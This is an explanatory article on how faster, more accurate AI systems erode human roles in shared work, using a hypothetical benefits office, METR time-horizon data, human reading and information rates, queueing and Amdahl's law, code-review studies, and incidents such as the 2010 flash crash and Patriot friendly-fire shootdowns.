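# Erosion of human roles as AI outpaces the speed and competence of its operators

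## Background: how people and AI systems share work

Many people now do part of their work with an AI system, which is software that can write text, produce computer code, read images or recommend decisions. For example, a translator may correct a machine's draft, and a programmer may describe a feature and then check the code the system produces. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late 2025, 21% of American workers told the Pew Research Center that they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. A person and an AI system that jointly produce one result or decision are called a human-AI team.

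When a person and an AI system share work, the system improves from year to year much more than the person does. It may eventually finish its part long before she finishes hers and be right more often. She is then the slowest part of the process, and it is no longer obvious what her work adds. Erosion of a human role means that the result depends less and less on the person, even though she keeps a place in the process and can keep the same job title.

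Augmentation means using AI to make a person more capable while that person still directs the work. Autonomous systems carry out a task without anyone directing the steps. Some people who worry about advanced AI prefer augmentation because a person directing the work can catch a mistake before it takes effect, and because people keep the knowledge of how to do the job. This argument holds only if the person still has something to contribute, which depends on how their abilities compare with the AI's.

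### An office of ten caseworkers

A hypothetical office that decides applications for a public benefit employs ten caseworkers, each with 400 working minutes a day. Without AI, a caseworker takes 40 minutes per case. She spends 32 minutes on research and drafting (reading the file, looking up the rules and writing a decision with reasons) and 8 on judgement (weighing the evidence and deciding whether to grant or refuse the application).

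Each caseworker therefore decides 10 cases a day, and the office decides 100. Of the office's 4,000 daily minutes, 3,200 go on research and drafting and 800 on judgement. (The numbers are invented, and no real office is so even. Some files take five minutes and some take a week.)

Now the office buys an AI system that can read files and write decisions. The table lists several ways the caseworkers could share the work with it, from the most human involvement to the least.

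| Role | What happens in the office | If the caseworker does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work with AI help | She researches, drafts and decides, and asks the system for a summary or a check when she wants one | The case does not move |
| Collaborating | She and the system pass the draft back and forth, and each writes parts of it | The case stops half-finished |
| Approving | The system researches the case and drafts a decision, which she accepts or rejects before the letter goes out | The decision waits |
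| Monitoring | The system decides and sends the letter, while she watches the stream of decisions and can step in | The decision takes effect |
| Absent | The system decides, and nobody looks at individual cases | The decision takes effect |

Scales of this kind go back to 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from the person doing the whole job to the computer doing it without having to tell anyone. They wanted to know how much control people could and should have over undersea vehicles that operated partly on their own. Hallsworth, who recounts this history in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, thinks the scale has held up well since then in aviation, nuclear power and manufacturing.

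A five-level scale is less detailed than a ten-level one, but it keeps the most important distinction, between approving and monitoring. Decisions wait for an approver but go ahead unless a monitor stops them. When work piles up, an overloaded approver therefore delays the office's letters, but an overloaded monitor lets them go out on time with mistakes in them.

Augmentation describes the upper rows. Further down, in the approving row, the caseworker reacts to a draft she did not write, about a file she may not have read. An office can also fit several rows at once. For example, nobody may check how the system searched the file, while a caseworker still approves every refusal. The name of a role is a poor guide to what the person in it does, since someone who studies each draft and someone who clicks "accept" two hundred times a day are both approvers.

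### What the person adds

The marginal human contribution is the quality of the team's result minus the quality the AI would reach alone:

$$\text{marginal human contribution} = Q_{\text{team}} - Q_{\text{AI}}$$

Here Q can be any agreed measure of quality, such as the percentage of cases that the office decides correctly. Suppose caseworkers alone get 85% right, the system alone gets 90%, and the two together get 93%. The marginal human contribution is then 3 percentage points. This team also shows complementarity, which means that it does better than either the person or the AI alone.

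Suppose instead that the team gets 88% right. The contribution is now minus 2 points, and the office would have made fewer mistakes without its caseworkers. Experimenters have found real teams in this position. The manager may not notice, because she compares this year's 88% with the 85% of the years before the system arrived and sees a real improvement. To see the loss too, she would have to run the system by itself, at least on old files, and score it.

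The caseworkers' contribution, which is the team's accuracy minus the system's accuracy alone, can also shrink while they work exactly as before. If next year's system gets 93% right by itself and the team still gets 93%, the caseworkers will add nothing, even though they are no worse at the job.

This measure covers only the quality of results. It leaves out the time a person's step adds, and it does not determine who should have the final say. That depends partly on legitimacy, the right to decide for others in a way they have reason to accept.

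### Being faster and being right more often

An AI system can overtake a person in speed or in accuracy, and either can happen without the other.

An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. But they fail to complete many tasks. For GDPval, a test by the AI developer OpenAI, professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and graded the results without knowing who had produced them. In 2025, they judged the best model's work at least as good as the human expert's in just under half of the tasks. Margondai and colleagues warn that the speed advantage, which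 many people put at a hundredfold, leaves out the human effort of specifying the task, checking the answer and fitting it into other work.

It is rarer for an AI system to outperform people while working more slowly, but this happened at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Two Google DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and better than most contestants. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal notation, and the programs then needed days of computing, while contestants get nine hours. A year later, another DeepMind system, Gemini Deep Think, scored 35 points within the human time limit, working from the problems in ordinary language.

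Whether people or AI agents perform better can depend on how much time they have. Stanford's AI Index reported in 2025 that the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts outscored the agents two to one.

A system's speed and accuracy affect an office differently. If a system drafts a decision in seconds but gets one case in four wrong, the caseworkers' checks are valuable, but everyone has to wait for them. If it takes two days per file but rarely errs, it holds up the caseworkers, who could decide sooner by themselves, though less well. A caseworker's position is weakest when the system is both fast and accurate, because waiting for her then causes the most delay and improves decisions the least.

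### How capable AI systems are in late 2026

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled professionals on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent it then fits a curve of roughly this form:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the agent's predicted chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent runs.

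*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The newest models solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so the task set can't show the limit of their ability. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

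Outside statisticians trust the trend in METR's time horizons more than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The scale may also be uneven. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

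METR warns against drawing conclusions about jobs from a time horizon. Its tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. The people it times start each task without background, more like a new hire than a caseworker who has known the rules for ten years. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

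METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that progress on checkable tasks is still exponential. Models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement, and they fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. METR still rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on this work and those of a year earlier clearly below it, which is hard to reconcile with the staff's finding unless models can clear the bar without producing useful designs.

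Developers' own figures come from real work, but each company is assessing itself. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, working without help, rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These rates don't measure the share of OpenAI's research that AI leads, and the company describes people as still central to that research.

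Agents can handle only shorter tasks if they must succeed more than half the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards in the agents' favour. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours at the same success rate. The caseworkers' 32 minutes of research and drafting fall between Naam's estimates and METR's. Neither set of figures transfers directly from software research to casework, but an office that relied on METR's benchmark would hand over the drafting, while one that relied on Naam's estimates would hesitate.

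METR also investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI, but Naam points to work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. Outsiders cannot easily determine the cause because Anthropic redacted a good deal of METR's report. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR found that much of the gain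 came from researchers who used the models as assistants and kept control of the work, which places them in the upper rows of the table, though it saw signs that "fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

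## How much faster AI systems work than the people who direct them

An AI system can outpace its operator by answering questions sooner (lower latency), by taking in or giving out more information per unit of time (higher bandwidth), and by running as many copies at once. For example, an office can run a hundred instances of one model, each on a different case.

People can delay an AI system by working slowly or by being unavailable, and each problem calls for a different remedy. Suppose an AI agent working on a benefit case has to ask a caseworker 20 questions, and she can answer each in a minute. If she replies at once, the questions add 20 minutes to the case. If she is busy with other work and replies after half an hour on average, they add ten hours, although she has done no more work on the case. Reading faster would hardly reduce that delay, so the office would need someone on call.

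AI systems usually take seconds or minutes to respond, depending on how much text they receive. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* compared how long four models took to begin answering as their inputs grew. The wait increased at a roughly constant rate for the two Claude models and at an increasing rate for the two GPT-5.6 models.

Running more copies of an AI system lets an office handle more cases at once, but it doesn't make any single case faster. An office that can pay for the computing can add a copy in minutes, whereas it has to recruit and train a new caseworker.

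### How fast people read, write and choose

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300. Researchers had long cited 300 as the norm, partly because of tests that used very easy 30-word paragraphs.

Writing is much slower. The New York Times (2024) reported that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study typed an average of 51 words a minute.

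Language models produce text in tokens, which are pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, a token is about three-quarters of an English word. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* reports 54 tokens a second for Astra and 52 for Opus 5, both at their highest reasoning settings. Astra's speed comes to roughly 2,400 words a minute, which is ten times as fast as an average adult reads and almost fifty times as fast as one types. A smaller OpenAI model reached 104 tokens a second in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra*.

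A single model is therefore nowhere near a hundred times as fast as its reader. At high settings it also spends many of its tokens on intermediate reasoning, so the finished letter takes longer than these speeds suggest. The gap is wider for reading. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's flagship model accepts up to a million tokens at once. A caseworker would need almost eight working days to read that much without pausing to think.

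Words per minute cannot measure how fast someone plays a video game or solves a puzzle, so researchers also count bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Coupé, Oh and colleagues multiplied the information in a syllable by the number of syllables spoken per second, and found that speech carries about 39 bits a second in each of 17 languages (*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, 2019). A syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits depending on the language, but languages with less information per syllable tend to be spoken faster, so their information rates are roughly equal (CNRS, *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*).

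The estimate of 39 bits a second depends on how well one can predict the next syllable, because a predictable syllable carries little information. Coupé and colleagues predicted each syllable from only the one before it. Kamper (2026), in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, used language models that take in much more context and estimated about 25 to 28 bits a second for English audiobooks.

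Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, propose a lower figure for human behaviour in general, about 10 bits a second. They count only the differences that matter to the task, so a typist who hits a key slightly harder conveys nothing extra. An expert types 120 words a minute, or two a second, and English text carries about one bit per character because so much of it is predictable:

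$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

Meister told The Transmitter that people perceive at about the same rate as they move, which would mean that slow fingers aren't all that holds the typist back. His evidence includes blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. One record-holder studied his cube for 5.5 seconds before he began to solve it. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second.

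Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep a body standing and walking. Counting them would raise the rate enormously. He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which include reviewing a case.

The figure of 10 bits a second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister list measurements from 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with reading at 28 to 45. An office also can't use the figure to work out how long a review should take. A decision to grant or refuse carries at most one bit, so at 10 bits a second a caseworker would decide ten cases every second. She spends her time reading the file and weighing its contents, and her reading speed sets a minimum for how long that takes.

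### Twenty-four seconds a case

Suppose the ten caseworkers' AI system drafts 10,000 decisions a day and the law requires a person to see every one. The office has 4,000 working minutes a day, which leaves 24 seconds for each decision. At the average reading speed Brysbaert reports, a caseworker can read 95 words in that time.

Before the system arrived, the caseworker spent 8 minutes per case on judgement alone, twenty times as long as she does now. The office would need 200 caseworkers to keep spending 8 minutes on every case. Its ten caseworkers could give that much time to only 500 cases a day, or one in twenty.

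An AI system doesn't need to be unusually fast to draft letters on this scale. At Astra's measured speed, one copy writes a 1,000-word letter in about 25 seconds, while a caseworker needs more than four minutes just to read it. Ten copies could write 10,000 such letters in about seven hours. Reading the files and reasoning about them would take more computing, which the office could supply by running more copies.

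Reviewers in ordinary companies describe the same pressure. Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, which draws on a panel discussion with people from industry, reports that someone with no expertise in a subject can now produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. The person drafting used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but these shares have roughly swapped. Some reviewers said they sometimes "let it go" because they could not keep up. A panel is weak evidence for the exact percentages, but the hours of correction are believable because reading the report once takes 84 minutes at 400 words a page.

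### Why delays grow before the reviewer is full

A caseworker who spends 8 minutes on each draft can review 50 a day. It might seem that she will keep up as long as fewer than 50 arrive, and in the long run she will, but the cases may wait a long time. The simplest standard model of a queue gives the average time a case spends with her, from its arrival until she finishes it:

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

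Here μ is the number of cases she can review per day and λ is the number that arrive. In the model, cases arrive at random moments, some take much longer than others, and she handles them in order.

| Cases arriving per day | Average time with the caseworker | Average number of cases with her |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 days | 4 |
| 45 | 0.2 days | 9 |
| 48 | 0.5 days | 24 |
| 49 | 1 day | 49 |
| 50 or more | No limit | The backlog keeps growing |

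Going from 45 cases a day to 49 adds 9% to her work but makes the delay five times as long, because cases arrive unevenly. On a quiet morning she runs out of cases, and she cannot save the idle half-hour for a busy afternoon. The closer she is to full capacity, the less spare time she has to clear a backlog.

Real offices can have shorter queues than this if caseworkers draw from one shared pile, so that nobody sits idle while a colleague is swamped, or if all cases take about the same time. Neither change raises the limit of 50 reviews per person. A manager who wants short delays must therefore either leave caseworkers some slack, which looks like waste on a timesheet, or press them to spend less than 8 minutes on each case, which makes the reviews shallower.

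When a person only monitors, no queue builds up to show that there is trouble. A caseworker who can inspect only 50 of her 1,000 letters a day never sees the other 950. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways groups of AI agents can fail. The problem is worse when agents pass work to one another, because many steps can follow a mistake before a person sees it.

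### Trading and missile defence

Long before language models existed, machines in some fields were already acting faster than people could react. A person needs about a quarter of a second to respond to a simple, expected signal, and much longer to understand a surprise. Automated trading programs can place and cancel orders in thousandths of a second or less.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to a report that September by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already nervous market. Its staff had set the program to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, with no limit on price or time. As volume rose, the program sold faster. High-frequency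 traders passed more than 27,000 contracts back and forth among themselves in 14 seconds. Prices recovered after the futures exchange automatically halted trading for five seconds.

People chose the program's settings beforehand. During those 14 seconds, no trader could have worked out what was happening, let alone agreed on a response. Afterwards, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

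Staff at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had time to respond to a software error but failed to prevent heavy losses. On 1 August 2012, the firm switched on new software that a technician had failed to copy to one of eight servers. Old code on that server began sending orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 for its customers, and lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, employees made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked.

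As monitors, Knight's employees had the authority to stop the trading at any moment, but for 45 minutes they did not know what to stop, and the firm lost about $10 million a minute. A monitor's delay therefore includes the time she needs to notice a problem and find its source, which can be far longer than her reaction time.

In missile defence, the attack determines how long operators have to respond. Patriot, the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless the operator monitoring it intervenes. The automatic mode exists because a ballistic missile may leave too little time for approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

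The first friendly aircraft that Patriot missiles shot down in the 2003 Iraq war was a British Tornado, on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that Patriot had classified the returning jet as a missile homing in on radar, and that the jet's identification signal had not registered. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited.

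The system then shot down an American F/A-18 on 2 April. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander responding to a false missile track ordered the launchers made ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired without an order to fire.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the approving role, and the crew that shot down the F/A-18 had, in effect, the monitoring role. Friendly airmen died in both cases. A minute gave operators time to press a button but not to investigate a classification that looked right. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators learned to trust the software, and it called for more operator involvement. Greater involvement suits a war like this one, in which friendly aircraft flew thousands of missions and enemy missiles were few.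 Under a heavy missile attack, extra checks could take long enough to let a missile through.

### Do summaries and better displays close the gap?

A caseworker with 24 seconds cannot read a file, but she can read a 95-word summary. Officials relied on summaries to save time long before AI, but a caseworker who reads only the summary can judge only what it contains. If an applicant missed a deadline because of a hospital stay, and the summary mentions only the missed deadline, the caseworker will refuse the claim and see nothing on her screen to suggest a mistake.

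The caseworker now depends on whoever or whatever wrote the summary. If the same system also drafted the decision, one misreading of the file can affect both, and the summary will seem to confirm the draft. Having a second system write the summary makes this less likely, but she then relies on that system. She can recover some independence by comparing a few complete files with their summaries each day, but the office has to give her time to do it.

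Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, makes the most detailed case for better displays. A person can't give an agent information much faster than by speaking, which Loosmore puts at about 20 bits a second. But an agent can show its results as a diagram or dashboard, which Loosmore says would convey "orders of magnitude more bits per second" than a prose summary.

Loosmore offers no measurements for this claim and concedes that researchers know little about the limits of human vision here. The available measurements suggest otherwise. Recognising objects, the fastest activity on Zheng and Meister's list, runs at 30 to 50 bits a second, hardly faster than reading. A good chart can still save a caseworker time, for example by making it obvious that one district refuses claims at ten times the usual rate. It does so by leaving out almost everything about the individual claims, so it has the same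 weakness as a summary.

Presenting the text faster helps less. Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?* cites a laboratory maximum of about 800 words a minute with comprehension. The readers saw one word at a time in a fixed spot, so they did not have to move their eyes. Even at that pace, which nobody could keep up for a working day, a reader would cover 320 words in 24 seconds.

Loosmore also expects human review time to fall towards zero as automated checks and other agents take over verification. This is welcome for some checks, because a program that confirms a payment matches the official rate table is more reliable than a tired caseworker, and anyone can test it. It is harder to use such a program to check whether an applicant's explanation is believable. If another AI system makes that judgement, review is fast because the caseworker is no longer doing the review.

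### Brain-computer interfaces

Some technologists hope to speed up communication between people and AI by connecting brains directly to computers. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, presents this as a route to "symbiosis" with AI. Such implants already help people who have lost the ability to speak or move, because they bypass the damaged pathway between brain and muscles.

A healthy caseworker has no damaged pathway for an implant to bypass. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes the signals an implant can record from the rate at which a person forms an intention, selects it and confirms it as her own. More electrodes record more signals and reduce decoding errors, but they do much less to help a person form the next intention faster. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that someone communicating through an advanced implant may be no faster than someone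 making a phone call.

The implant industry's estimate is similar. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, writing for the implant company Paradromics, accepts a ceiling of less than 50 bits a second for perception and behaviour, although a higher figure would help the company market the bandwidth of its implants. Jiang leaves open whether thought runs faster than behaviour reveals, because all existing estimates come from people using their ordinary senses and muscles.

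A brain implant that delivered a whole case file in a second would save the caseworker some reading if she could make sense of it in that form, which nobody has demonstrated. She would still have to decide whether the applicant's story fits the documents. An implant might also detect that she is leaning towards "approve" before she has made up her mind. Jiang points out that a person can prepare an action and then cancel it, so an office that acted on the early signal would save a few seconds but would be acting without her decision.

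## How the human share of a task limits the speed of the whole

A caseworker cannot read or decide much faster than she does now, so a faster AI system shortens only its own part of each case. Computer designers faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when some hoped to build faster machines by running many processors side by side.

Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, argued that adding processors would speed up computers less than its advocates expected. About 40% of the instructions a computer executed went on "data management housekeeping". These steps seemed to need to run one after another, so extra processors could not share them. He thought designers might halve the housekeeping but were very unlikely to cut it to a third. With housekeeping reduced that far, the computer would run only five to seven times as fast, even if everything else took no time. He concluded that work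 on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing sped up by nearly as much.

Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but other people turned his argument into a formula, now called Amdahl's law. For work that people share with an AI system, let h be the share of the original time that stays human and k the speed-up of the rest. The whole task then speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{k}}$$

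In the caseworkers' office, judgement takes 8 of the 40 minutes per case, so the human share, h, is 0.2. An AI system that researches and drafts ten times as fast as a caseworker cuts the other 32 minutes to 3.2. A case then takes 11.2 minutes, and the office decides 3.6 times as many cases in the same time. A system a hundred times as fast multiplies output by 4.8. No system can multiply it by more than 5, because the 8 minutes of judgement remain.

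| Speed-up of research and drafting | Cases a day with 8 minutes of judgement | Judgement as a share of the time per case | Cases a day with 2 minutes of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20% | 118 |
| 10 times | 357 | 71% | 769 |
| 100 times | 481 | 96% | 1,724 |
| No limit | 500 | 100% | 2,000 |

Once the system is a hundred times as fast as a caseworker, making it ten times faster again saves 17 seconds a case. Cutting her judgement time by one minute saves more than three times as much, and cutting it from 8 minutes to 2 raises the maximum output from 5 times the original to 20 times. A manager who wants still more decisions has little reason to buy a faster system and a strong reason to shorten or remove the human step. The formula counts the caseworker's 8 minutes only as delay and does not measure how many wrong decisions she prevents in that time.

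More accurate AI drafts do not necessarily shorten a reviewer's work. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models projects in which a person sets up the task, an AI attempts it, and the person reviews the result. She cannot tell whether the output is correct before reviewing it, so she commits the same review capacity to every project. If the share of correct drafts rises from 90% to 99%, she has fewer mistakes to fix but just as many drafts to check.

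### Review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies offer some of the best evidence on this bottleneck because their tools record each step of the work. A programmer submits a finished change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double accepted pull requests per engineer within twelve months. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. The paper's main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain, based on comparing developers with their own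 earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer's load therefore roughly doubled, and the company changed how it reviewed code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
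|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Since the volume of pull requests had tripled, these shares imply that the number with a human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, about in line with the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but the records don't include this.

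Delays grew until, at the worst point in 2025, one in ten accepted pull requests took more than about 66 hours from the first saved change to acceptance. That figure fell in early 2026 because the company let more changes bypass its human reviewers. The reviewers had not caught up. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took more than 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

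The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals are a crude measure, because they miss faults nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain, and He and colleagues do not rule out such problems. The company placed no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest, so other companies may see a smaller increase in output.

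### From more code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed work beyond the accepted change, toward a product that people use. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write code while the developer supervises; and autonomous agents, which carry out a whole assignment alone.

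Developers using autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes), worked on 50% more projects and produced 30% more releases (packaged versions of their software). As Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, the researchers calculated no effect on releases for autonomous agents, because those agents cannot release software directly. It is therefore fairer to compare the 30% increase in releases with the 140% increase in commits from autocomplete and interactive agents together.

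The gains from interactive agents shrank at almost every stage. Developers changed 741% more lines of code, but made only 109% more commits, opened 65% more pull requests and published 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They did not time that work, so they infer the bottleneck from the shrinking gains. The release count would also understate the growth in finished software if each release now contains more improvements.

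To see how tight the bottleneck is, they fitted a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort. Two numbers describe a stage. The first, θ, is the percentage by which its output rises when 1% more material arrives from the stage before, starting from the original way of working. The second, σ, measures how easily extra material can make up for a shortage of effort. At zero, it cannot do so at all. For autocomplete, the best fit was a θ of 0.75 and a σ of 0.25. If the material arriving at a stage grew without limit and effort there stayed the same, output would grow by a factor of

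$$(1-\theta)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}} = 0.25^{-1/3} \approx 1.59$$

Unlimited code would thus raise output at the next stage by only 59%. When σ is one half, the formula becomes 1/(1 − θ), which has the same form as Amdahl's ceiling of 1/h. Demirer and colleagues describe the model as highly stylised, and it fits the newer tools less well. At the stage after lines of code, interactive agents increased the number of files developers worked on by 187%, probably because these agents also do some of the work at later stages, which moves the bottleneck closer to the finished product.

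Users may be another bottleneck. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings for new apps, which Demirer and colleagues took as a measure of use, did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings in their first three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have time to find and try them, but the data don't show which.

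### Where Amdahl's law misleads

This use of Amdahl's law assumes the human share from the old way of working, but AI changes what people have to do. The caseworker used to spend 8 minutes judging a file she had just read herself. If the system reads the file for her, she has to trust its account or check it. Four minutes of checking would lengthen the human step to 12 minutes and lower the maximum speedup from 5 times to 3.3 times. If checking took as long as the original research and drafting, the office would gain nothing. He et al. found a smaller effect of this kind. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to acceptance than the same developer's other pull requests.

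The formula also holds only if the caseworker waits while the system drafts. In practice, the system can prepare the next case while she judges the current one. A system that drafts four times as fast as she did would finish each draft in 8 minutes, just as she finishes judging the previous case. The office would reach five times its old output, rather than the 2.5 times given by the formula. Overlapping the steps lets the office reach its maximum output with a slower system, but does not increase that maximum.

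Hiring more people raises the limit. Ten more caseworkers would double the number of decisions, because each can work on her own files. Eastwood reports that Demirer similarly suggests moving staff and other resources to the late stages of software development. But hiring helps less when everyone works on the same complicated project. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, a rule from software management that communication effort grows with the square of the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and twenty form 190. The paper applies Amdahl's law to the share of a task that is new enough to need human judgement, and assumes that extra AI agents cannot speed up that share. Its simulations show the consequences of this assumption but do not test it.

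People with faster tools may also take on larger tasks. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times for three physics and engineering programs running on 1,024 processors. The sequential share of the work was between 0.4% and 0.8%, and Amdahl's law predicts a speed-up of only about 110 to 200 times for shares that size. Gustafson explained that scientists with a bigger computer usually run a more detailed simulation rather than the same one in less time, and that the sequential steps, such as loading the program, take about as long as before.

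His argument applies to the office if the system uses its extra speed to do more work on each case. It could compare each application with a thousand earlier decisions instead of five, and the caseworker would still decide only once. The argument does not apply if the office uses the speed to take on more cases, since each one needs another 8 minutes of judgement. Making each task larger can also add to the human work. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so a reviewer who wanted to read every line had more to read.

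### Slowing the input or giving up review

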